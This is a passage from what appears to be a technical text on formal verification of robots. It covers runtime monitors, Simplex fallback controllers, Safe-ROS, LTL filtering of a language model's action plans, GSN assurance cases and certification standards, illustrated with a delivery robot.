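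Another comment on the post dismisses the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible. It adds that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee. If the guarantee has conditions, a monitor can check whether they still hold. A more sympathetic commenter wanted to keep the part of the plan that concerns software security. The approach has better prospects there because a program's surroundings are largely other programs, which can have an exact semantics.

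### Three verdicts

A runtime monitor reads the robot's trace as it grows and compares it with a specification. At any moment it has only a finite beginning *u* of the trace, so it needs three verdicts:

- *satisfied*, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies the specification;
- *violated*, if no continuation does;
- *undecided*, if some continuations do and others don't.

| Specification | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? |
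|---|---|---|
| G ¬(*moving* ∧ *contact*) | No | Yes, on contact |
| F *at charger* | Yes, on arrival | No |
| *locked* U *at recipient* | Yes, if the robot arrives with the parcel locked | Yes, if the compartment opens early |
| G(*low* → F *charging*) | No | No |
| G(*low* → F[0,600] *charging*) | No | Yes, after 600 s without charging |

The fourth specification, the recharging rule, can't be monitored. Whatever has happened so far, the robot might charge from now on, which would satisfy the formula, or it might have a low battery and never charge again, which would violate it, so the verdict is never settled. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks call a specification monitorable if, after every finite trace, some finite continuation would settle the verdict. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes the rule monitorable.

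The first specification is monitorable, but a monitor can reach a definite verdict on it only after the robot has hit someone. To prevent the collision, a monitor has to check something that fails earlier, such as the assumption about the brakes.

### A ModelPlex check for the brakes

ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a monitor from a model in differential dynamic logic and proves that the monitor is correct. It was the source of the runtime checks for the obstacle-avoidance theorems. For the braking model, suppose the robot measures its distance *d* and speed *v*, and then measures *d*⁺ and *v*⁺ after a time *t*⁺. The monitor must decide whether the model could have made the same move:

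⟨*cycle*⟩(*d* = *d*⁺ ∧ *v* = *v*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺).

Three steps turn this formula into arithmetic.

1. The controller either brakes or accelerates, so the formula splits into two cases joined by "or". In the first case *a* = −*B*. In the second *a* = *A*, and the condition *safe* must have been true of the old values *d* and *v*.
2. Under constant acceleration, the equations of motion have a simple solution. After *t*⁺ seconds, the speed is *v* + *at*⁺ and the distance is *d* − *vt*⁺ − *a*(*t*⁺)²/2.
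3. The limits on the motion become 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε and *v*⁺ ≥ 0. Checking the speed at the end is enough, because it starts at or above zero and changes in a straight line.

The monitor therefore requires 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε, *v*⁺ ≥ 0, and one of these two lines:

- *v*⁺ = *v* − *Bt*⁺ and *d*⁺ = *d* − *vt*⁺ + *B*(*t*⁺)²/2;
- *safe*, *v*⁺ = *v* + *At*⁺ and *d*⁺ = *d* − *vt*⁺ − *A*(*t*⁺)²/2.

If every move passes the monitor's check, the robot has visited only states that the model can reach, so the safety theorem applies to the real run. In the flooded corridor, the robot starts braking at 2.1 m/s. Under the model, its speed after 0.1 s can only be 1.9 m/s if it is braking or 2.2 m/s if it is accelerating. The measured speed is 2.0 m/s, which matches neither, so the monitor raises the alarm after one cycle.

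The derivation also reveals a gap in the model. A stopped robot fails the check because braking at zero speed would immediately make its speed negative, so the model lets no time pass. The engineer has to add a third option in which a stationary robot keeps *a* = 0.

The monitor also needs a tolerance for sensor error. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, which is the discrepancy after one cycle on the wet floor. The monitor could allow 0.1 m/s and compare the current speed with the speed when braking began, but it could then take up to three cycles to detect the weak brakes. The type of sensor matters too, because one that counts wheel turns will read zero if the wheels lock and the robot slides.

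### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor needs something to do when it raises an alarm. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller without a proof normally drives the system. A simple verified controller is ready to take over, and a decision module chooses between the two. The fallback controller must come with a set *R* of recoverable states, and three conditions must hold:

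- every state in *R* is safe;
- from any state in *R*, the fallback controller keeps the system in *R*;
- the decision module leaves the complex controller in charge for another cycle only if the system will still be in *R* at the end of that cycle, whatever the complex controller does.

For the delivery robot, the fallback is full braking and *R* contains the states in which *d* > *v*²/(2*B*), which is the loop invariant from the stopping-distance proof. The third condition is the inequality *safe*, so the existing theorem applies.

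The set *R* also depends on the assumptions. At 2.1 m/s on a dry floor, it includes every distance above 1.10 m, but in the flooded corridor the limit is 2.205 m. The decision module uses the dry figure, so it calculates that the robot can still recover when it no longer can. Switching from the complex controller to the fallback doesn't help, because both use the same brakes on the same floor.

### Safe-ROS

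Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a similar arrangement for a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store. Ordinary ROS navigation software drives the robot. A separate safety function, written in the agent language Gwendolen, has a single plan, which is to send a stop signal and add the belief *stopped* if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small program between the navigation software and the motors passes on velocity commands unless the agent has requested a stop, in which case it replaces them with zero.

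They verified the agent with AJPF and a model of the small program with Dafny:

| Part | What they proved |
|---|---|
| Agent | If it believes that it is too close, it eventually believes that it has stopped |
| Program between navigation and motors | After a stop request, every velocity command becomes zero; without one, commands pass unchanged |

In the simulated store, the agent had to stop the robot often. Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the path planner to keep its routes out of unsafe areas, but the agent still intervened several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped each time. They do not report how many trials they ran, so these tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

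The proof about the agent is weaker than it sounds, because the agent's plan adds the belief *stopped* right after sending the signal, without measuring anything. The property would hold even if the signal never reached the motors. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, as Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge, because AJPF can't express explicit timing. A rule that reacts at 5 cm requires a fast response and a slow-moving robot. With the delivery robot's brakes and a reaction time of 0.1 s, it would work only below about 0.3 m/s.

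The Dafny model also shows that stopping the robot depends on the navigation software. A stop request only sets a flag, and the program sends a zero velocity when the next velocity command arrives from that software. If the navigation software freezes and sends no commands, the program sends nothing either, and whether the robot stops depends on what its motors do without new commands. The safety function and the navigation software also share a laser scanner and a computer in this prototype. Benjumea and colleagues plan to use separate hardware in a final version, and they concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. An agent becomes more useful for responses that a cut-off can't perform, such as driving back to the door.

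### Filtering a language model's plan

Monitors can also check an action before the robot performs it. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), Yang, Raman and colleagues put such a monitor between a language model and a robot. Their system translates restrictions written in English into LTL and turns each formula into an automaton. When the language model proposes an action, the monitor calculates which state the automaton would enter. If the action would violate a restriction, the monitor rejects it and returns an explanation, and the language model proposes another action. They tested the system in a simulated household and on a real robot.

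For example, the formula ¬*in lift* U *door open* expresses the rule that the delivery robot may not enter the lift before its door is open. The automaton for this rule has three states: "still waiting", "door has opened" and "violated". If the model proposes entering the lift while the automaton is in the waiting state, the filter rejects the action. The model might then propose waiting for the door, which the filter accepts.

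The filter checks an action's predicted effect. If the prediction includes only the destination, "Drive to room 12" passes G ¬*laboratory* even when the shortest route crosses the laboratory. The filter also cannot propose actions, only reject them. If the language model never proposes going to the charger, the filter may accept every step, and the battery will still run out.

### When an alarm comes too late

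In the flooded corridor, the ModelPlex check raises the alarm 0.1 s after the robot begins to brake. At that moment the robot is moving at 2.0 m/s and is 0.90 m from the cupboard, but it needs 2.0 m to stop. It is already braking fully, which is the best available action, so it hits the cupboard at about 1.5 m/s with or without the monitor.

The same check would have helped if the robot had braked briefly at the entrance to the corridor, with nothing in front of it. It could then have replaced 2 m/s² with the measured 1 m/s² and either kept 2.41 m clear or driven more slowly. But a test at the entrance doesn't reveal a puddle halfway along. If the designers can't rule out puddles, the robot has to keep the larger distance all the way.

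| Assumption | Possible monitor | Is a safe action still available? |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes reach 2 m/s² | Compare the measured and expected loss of speed | Yes after a test in open space, often not in an emergency |
| The controller decides every 0.1 s | A separate timer that applies the brakes | Yes, if the stopping condition includes the timer's delay |
| People move at no more than 1.5 m/s | A tracker that estimates their speed | Yes, if they are still far enough away |
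| The detector reports everyone in range | A second sensor of a different type | Only if the second sensor finds the person in time |

For the third row, suppose a child runs towards the robot at 3 m/s while the robot is driving at 2 m/s on a dry floor. The robot needs up to 1.1 s to stop. In that time it covers 1.2 m and the child covers 3.3 m. The robot can therefore stop before they meet if the tracker detects the child's speed at a distance of 5 m, but not if it does so at 3 m.

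Stopping isn't always safe. Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot may stop next to a hazard, and a delivery robot that stops in a fire door can block an escape route. A better fallback might be to clear the doorway before stopping. That manoeuvre needs a working position estimate, a free path and enough charge, so its designers have to state and monitor these assumptions too.

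## Assurance cases and certification

The delivery robot has a stopping proof for its controller and a measured error rate for its person detector. Somebody still has to decide whether the two together show that the robot is acceptable in a building full of people. An assurance case sets out the grounds for that decision: a claim about the system, the reasoning behind it, and the evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Some standards require one, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

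Many engineers draw an assurance case's argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in the 1990s. Yan and colleagues list GSN's six main elements.

| Element | Role | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot can stop before it reaches a detected person |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Argue over each step from detection to standstill |
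| Context | Information that fixes what a goal means | "Strike" means contact while the robot is moving |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Nobody in the building moves faster than 1.5 m/s |
| Justification | The reason why a claim or argument is acceptable | 1.5 m/s exceeds every walking speed measured in the corridors |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | A checked proof, a test report |

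### A case for the delivery robot

An assurance case might have the top goal "the delivery robot does not strike people". No evidence could establish this for every building and every kind of behaviour, so the context limits the goal to one building and the robot's operational design domain. The strategy divides the goal into claims that separate pieces of evidence can support.

| Claim | Can a proof support it? | Other evidence needed |
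|---|---|---|
| The engineers have identified the ways in which the robot could strike someone | No | Hazard analysis, incident reports from similar robots |
| The sensors report every person within 3.0 m | No, except for small parts of the software | Tests with people of different sizes, clothing and postures |
| If the sensors report a person, the controller always leaves room to stop | Yes | Review of the model and its assumptions |
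| Each stop command takes effect within 0.1 s | In part, with a timed model of the software | Timing measurements on the robot's own computer |
| The brakes reach 2 m/s² on every floor in the building | No | Braking tests on the most slippery floor |
| The assumptions stay true in service | No, but a monitor with a correctness proof can check some of them | Field data, maintenance records |

The proof appears in one row, and most of its premises appear in the others. The main benefit of putting a proof into an assurance case is that these premises become claims that somebody has to support. For example, the case has to include a claim about the braking force, which the theorem takes as given.

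GSN doesn't ensure that the smaller claims add up to the larger one, so a reviewer has to judge whether they do. If the engineers forgot the row about the brakes, the tree would look complete and the proof would still be correct. Reviewers can get some help from tools such as Isabelle/SACM, which represents assurance cases in the theorem prover Isabelle. Isabelle can then check them for logical consistency, although a consistent argument can still leave out the brakes.

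The detector will usually limit the strength of the whole case. Suppose the robot meets 50 people a day and its detector misses one person in 10,000. It will then miss somebody about once every 200 days, however good the proof about the controller is. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is this low, the engineers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, or 600 days of driving by one robot.

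### From a requirement to a piece of evidence

Engineers usually verify a model in one tool and then cite the result in the assurance case by hand. If the model changes later, nothing forces them to update the citation. Yan and colleagues connect the two activities for robots modelled in RoboChart, the diagram language with a formal semantics. Their process has four steps:

1. An engineer enters each requirement into a tool called Kapture by filling in a sentence template.
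2. A program selects the matching assertion template and fills it in, which gives a formula or process that a verification tool can read.
3. RoboTool translates the RoboChart model, and FDR or PRISM checks the assertion. For some properties, Isabelle does so instead.
4. Another program converts the result into an evidence element and attaches it to the claim.

Each requirement has two links, one back to the claim that the software implements the requirement and one to a more specific claim, such as "FDR has verified the requirement". The last program uses the second link to find where to attach the result.

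There are nine requirement templates and eleven assertion templates, which cover five kinds of requirement.

| Kind | Example for the delivery robot | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed safety | After *person*, the robot gives the command *brake* | FDR |
| Timed safety | It does so within one time unit | FDR |
| General correctness | The controller can't deadlock | FDR or Isabelle |
| Probabilistic | The robot reaches its charger with probability at least 0.99 | PRISM |
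| Temporal | Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually charges | PRISM |

The probabilistic kind includes averages, such as the expected number of trips before the battery is empty.

### What the template sentence leaves out

The sentence the engineer reads should mean the same as the formal process the verification tool uses. For the delivery robot, the template for untimed safety gives "When *person* occurs, *brake* shall also be seen." The matching CSP process allows any event before *person*. After *person*, it allows only further *person* events until *brake* occurs, and then it starts again. FDR checks whether the robot's software refines this process in the traces model.

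A reader of the English sentence would probably misjudge two robots:

- A robot that sounds its horn and then brakes fails the check, because *horn* occurs between *person* and *brake*.
- A robot whose software hangs after *person*, with the wheels still turning, passes, because the traces model never requires an event to happen.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge the second point in an appendix, where they explain that this pattern is a safety property and doesn't force the required event to happen. They plan to add checks in richer models of CSP, such as the failures model.

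The gap matters in one of their examples, a controller for an industrial painting robot that charges paint particles with high voltage. Sparks could ignite the paint, so the controller must set the voltage to zero when its 24 V supply fails. One hazard in the analysis is that it doesn't, and the high voltage continues. The generated assertion rules out a controller that responds to the power failure with a different command, but not one that hangs at that moment. A deadlock check could reveal some hangs, but the four requirements listed for this controller don't include one.

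The assertion printed for this requirement also contains an error. After the first power failure, the process should restart, but it continues as the process for a different requirement, about another output of the controller. It would therefore not check the voltage setting at a second power failure. The error may be in the figure rather than in the program that generates the assertions.

### Results of the four case studies

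| Case study | Tool | Requirements | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | PRISM | 3 | The probability of an empty battery is below 0.5 at each of eight offices: true, with 643,972 states and 40–44 s per office |
| Controller for the painting robot | FDR | 4 | A sample report on the voltage setting: true, with 210,022 states and 4,674,325 transitions |
| Safety monitor of an underwater vehicle | Isabelle | 1 | The monitor is free of deadlock: proved |
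| Maintenance robot that unscrews laptop screens | FDR | 4 | None given |

Yan and colleagues report no failed property, so these studies include no example of a check catching a fault. They included a theorem prover, Isabelle, for cases like the underwater vehicle, whose model contains real numbers that FDR can't handle directly. Isabelle found the last line of the deadlock-freedom proof automatically. But deadlock freedom means only that the monitor can always take another step, and doesn't show that it prevents collisions, which is its purpose.

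The mail delivery robot is the most instructive case, because the paper prints the whole argument. The robot carries mail between eight offices, starts with 20 units of charge, and uses one unit per move. The top goal is that it delivers the mail to its destination. Three requirements support this goal:

- The probability of running out of power at each office is less than 0.5. A stranded robot stays where it is, so the probabilities for the eight offices add up. At 12% per office, the robot would strand itself in 96% of runs and still meet the requirement.
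- The average number of moves before the battery is empty is greater than 8. With 20 units and one unit per move, the robot can't run out in fewer than 20 moves, so this requirement can't fail.
- There is a path on which the robot never gets stuck. One such run is enough, however improbable it is.

The finished tree places three pieces of formal evidence beneath a goal about delivering mail, but the evidence does not support the goal, because a robot that nearly always strands itself could satisfy all three. The example comes from a PRISM teaching exercise and is used here to demonstrate the software, so it should not be read as a real safety case.

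The automated steps, apart from the verification itself, took less than 0.7 s in total for the largest example. The human effort is harder to judge, but Yan and colleagues estimate from their own experience that an engineer needs 5–10 minutes to enter a requirement into Kapture. Working by hand, an engineer needs 3–10 minutes to write an assertion and 1–2 minutes to link a result to the case. At these rates, 30 requirements would take 2.5–5 hours with the templates and 2–6 hours for an expert working without them, so the saving on a first version is uncertain. The templates help more if nobody on the team can write CSP.

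The paper also reports that the templates can't express requirements that one event must immediately follow another, and that they support conditions on data only in PRISM. The models are small compared with industrial ones. For Isabelle, an engineer still has to find the right claim and attach the result by hand.

### When the model changes

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers add a state in which the robot waits beside an occupied charger. When they rerun the process, RoboTool translates the new diagram, the tools check the same assertions, and the last program replaces each old result in the case with the new one. If a check now fails, the case records the failure and the claim counts as unsupported. The engineer has to open FDR or PRISM to find out why, because the program doesn't copy the counterexample into the case. If a requirement changes or an event is renamed, somebody has to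 edit the entry in Kapture before rerunning the process.

Yan and colleagues want to use the same process in robots that adapt while they operate. A component on the robot would repeat the checks before accepting a new behaviour and reject the behaviour if a check failed. The eight PRISM checks for the mail robot took about five and a half minutes in total on a modest laptop, so a robot would need something safe to do while the checks ran.

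The process reacts only to changes in the model. If the building's owner has the corridor floor polished, the RoboChart diagram stays the same, all the checks still pass, and the case looks up to date although the claim about the brakes may now be false. The mail robot's results apply to a battery of 20 units. The checks are easy to rerun with 15 units, but somebody first has to notice that the battery has aged.

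### Aviation: proof in place of some tests

Civil aviation has the most detailed official rules on formal evidence. DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how developers show that aircraft software meets its requirements. It grades software from level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Authorities in the United States and Europe accept both as a way of complying with their rules.

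| Conventional activity | Can formal analysis replace it under DO-333? |
|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements and design | Yes, where they are written in a formal notation |
| Tests of the code against its detailed requirements | Yes, in whole or in part |
| Measurement of how much of the code the tests exercised | Yes, but the developer must show by other means that the requirements are complete and the code does nothing unintended |
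| Tests that the program works on its target computer | No |

DO-333 sets conditions on the use of formal methods. The notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and semantics. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must state and justify every assumption. If the proof concerns the source code, the developer must also show that the compiler preserves the proved property. In VeriPhy, CakeML's verified compiler covers this step.

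These rules show how an authority can divide the work, though they don't apply to a robot in a corridor. A proof could replace tests of the function that computes the robot's stopping distance, but engineers would still have to run the program on the robot's own computer. DO-178C also takes the system's requirements as given, so another process has to establish whether they are the right ones. The proofs about the Rules of the Air for unmanned aircraft addressed part of that question by comparing an agent's decisions with those expected of a pilot.

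The proof tool needs approval too. DO-178C and its companion DO-330 set five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, based on the harm that a fault in the tool could do. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1 because it can put an error into the software. A model checker can only miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the software is at level A or B and the developer uses the tool's results to justify omitting other kinds of checks.

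### Standards for autonomous products and industrial robots

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety-case standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles without a human driver. The developer must present a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, and an independent assessor must examine it. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology or set a numerical limit on accidents. A proof can therefore serve as evidence alongside tests, simulation and field data, but it has no special status. The developer must also define indicators that show whether the safety case's claims remain true in service. For the delivery robot, one indicator could be how often the sensors first detect a person at less than 3.0 m.

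ISO 10218, by contrast, specifies what the robot must be able to do. Part 1 covers industrial robots and Part 2 covers their installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 edition, includes requirements for people and robots that share a workspace, previously in a separate document. It also gives more detail on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, but doesn't require a formal proof of any of them. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is a closer match for the delivery robot, since it isn't an industrial robot in the sense of ISO 10218.

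### European law

Standards are usually voluntary, but a machine must meet legal requirements before it can be sold in the European Union. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a 2006 directive. Machines that reach the market before that date must comply with the old directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). Industry groups have asked for more time before the regulation's cybersecurity provisions apply (CEMA, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026).

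The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. In the summer of 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's dates and its treatment of machinery.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to stand-alone AI systems |
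| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI embedded in products; for machinery, the corresponding requirements must apply through the Machinery Regulation |

The two AI Act dates come from the Council of the EU. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Omnibus keeps the requirements for high-risk AI in machines but moves them into the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't need two separate assessments. The European Commission still has to write these requirements. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards made for the AI Act.

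Only some machines with AI will fall under these requirements. A British government memorandum, included in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), gives two conditions. First, the AI must perform a safety function, or its failure must endanger health and safety. Second, the Machinery Regulation must provide for an outside body to assess that category of machine, even if the manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following a harmonised standard.

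If the delivery robot uses a neural network only to choose efficient routes, and a laser scanner without learned software stops it in front of people, the network has no safety function and the robot doesn't meet the first condition. The robot does meet it if a network detects people and triggers the brakes. Whether it also meets the second condition depends on the list in the Machinery Regulation, which includes safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer might argue that a network which stops learning before the robot is sold does not evolve. According to the memorandum, relatively few machines are likely to meet both conditions at present.

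The Machinery Regulation sets safety goals and lets the manufacturer choose how to meet them. The manufacturer can include a proof in the technical documentation, but a proof doesn't give the presumption of conformity that comes from following a harmonised standard.

### What one certificate covers

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (February 2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified an industrial arm that works near people without a fence. Mantis claims it is the first high-speed arm of this kind. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s and has a reach of 900 mm, so at full speed it covers its whole reach in 0.09 s. It detects objects around it and adjusts its speed.

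According to the release, the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to performance level d under ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. Level d means that a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, but at least once in ten million. The certificate therefore covers how reliably the hardware and software perform the specified functions, not everything the robot might do. Readers can also infer little about safety from the number of functions unless they know what each one does.

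In its release, Mantis Robotics cites Part 1 of ISO 10218, which covers the robot, but not Part 2, which covers its installation. A company that fits the arm with a knife still has to assess the danger from the knife. Mantis also claims that the arm eliminates the compromise between safety and speed. But the arm adjusts its speed around people, so its output presumably still depends on how often they come close.

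### How much weight formal evidence should carry

Supporters of formal evidence point to its precision. A proof shows exactly which property holds and under which assumptions. Anyone with the same model and tool can repeat the check, whereas a field test can never be repeated under quite the same conditions. Yan and colleagues keep their implementation in a private repository and offer it on request, but a regulator would need the model, the assertions and the tool versions as part of the case to repeat the check.

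Azaiez and colleagues note that some standards permit or recommend formal methods and some can require them. The highest level of the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating computer security, requires a formally verified design. Azaiez and colleagues also see a gap between what formal verification delivers and what regulators expect. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2020) says that one open challenge for autonomous robots is providing evidence that would persuade the public or a regulator.

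One reason is that an inspector who can judge a braking test may be unable to read a CSP process. Luckcuck argues that choosing what to model and which properties to check takes about as much skill as designing good tests or simulations. That may be true for the engineers, but it doesn't help an inspector who has experience only of tests. Sentence templates don't reliably solve this problem. The sentence about *person* and *brake* would mislead an inspector about the robot that hangs, and other templates are barely English. The mail robot's first requirement, for example, ends with the words "signal prob_target <0.5 shall also be true". An authority therefore needs at least one person, on its staff or hired independently, who can read the assertion itself. That person doesn't have to follow the proof, because a program can check it.

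Tools are another source of doubt. A result about the painting robot depends on Kapture, the assertion generator, RoboTool and FDR, and a fault in any of them could cause a false property to be reported as true. PRISM normally calculates probabilities by repeated approximation, so a result very close to the required limit may also be wrong. Qualifying a tool addresses such doubts, but it takes time and money and applies to a particular version. Developers can also reduce their dependence on any one tool by checking a property with two unrelated tools, or by using a prover such as Isabelle, in which a small core program checks every step.

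Yan and colleagues compared the assertions from their generator with ones written independently in earlier work, and both sets gave the same verdicts on the same models. This is useful evidence, but different assertions that agree on one model can still disagree on another. Yan and colleagues also cite work on patterns that record a verification tool's assumptions and limits in the assurance case, where a reviewer can question them.

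The most serious objection is that a proof can make a weak argument look strong. A reader who sees "verified by PRISM" three times under a goal may not ask whether the three properties support it. Defenders of formal verification can reply that a test report can be just as irrelevant to the claim above it, and that an exact property at least lets a reader find the mismatch. The mail robot example supports both sides. Its argument looks convincing as a diagram, but a few lines of arithmetic show that the requirements are weak. Nobody could do that arithmetic if the battery were only required to be "adequate".

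Luckcuck recommends combining proofs with other techniques in an assurance case rather than relying on proofs alone. He cites a study in which researchers used a simple simulation to reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that had appeared during a robot's field test. Simulation can also test the formal requirements. An engineer could use the model checker to generate runs that satisfy every requirement, then replay a few of them for the inspector. One of those runs could show the mail robot stranded at an office with the mail still aboard.
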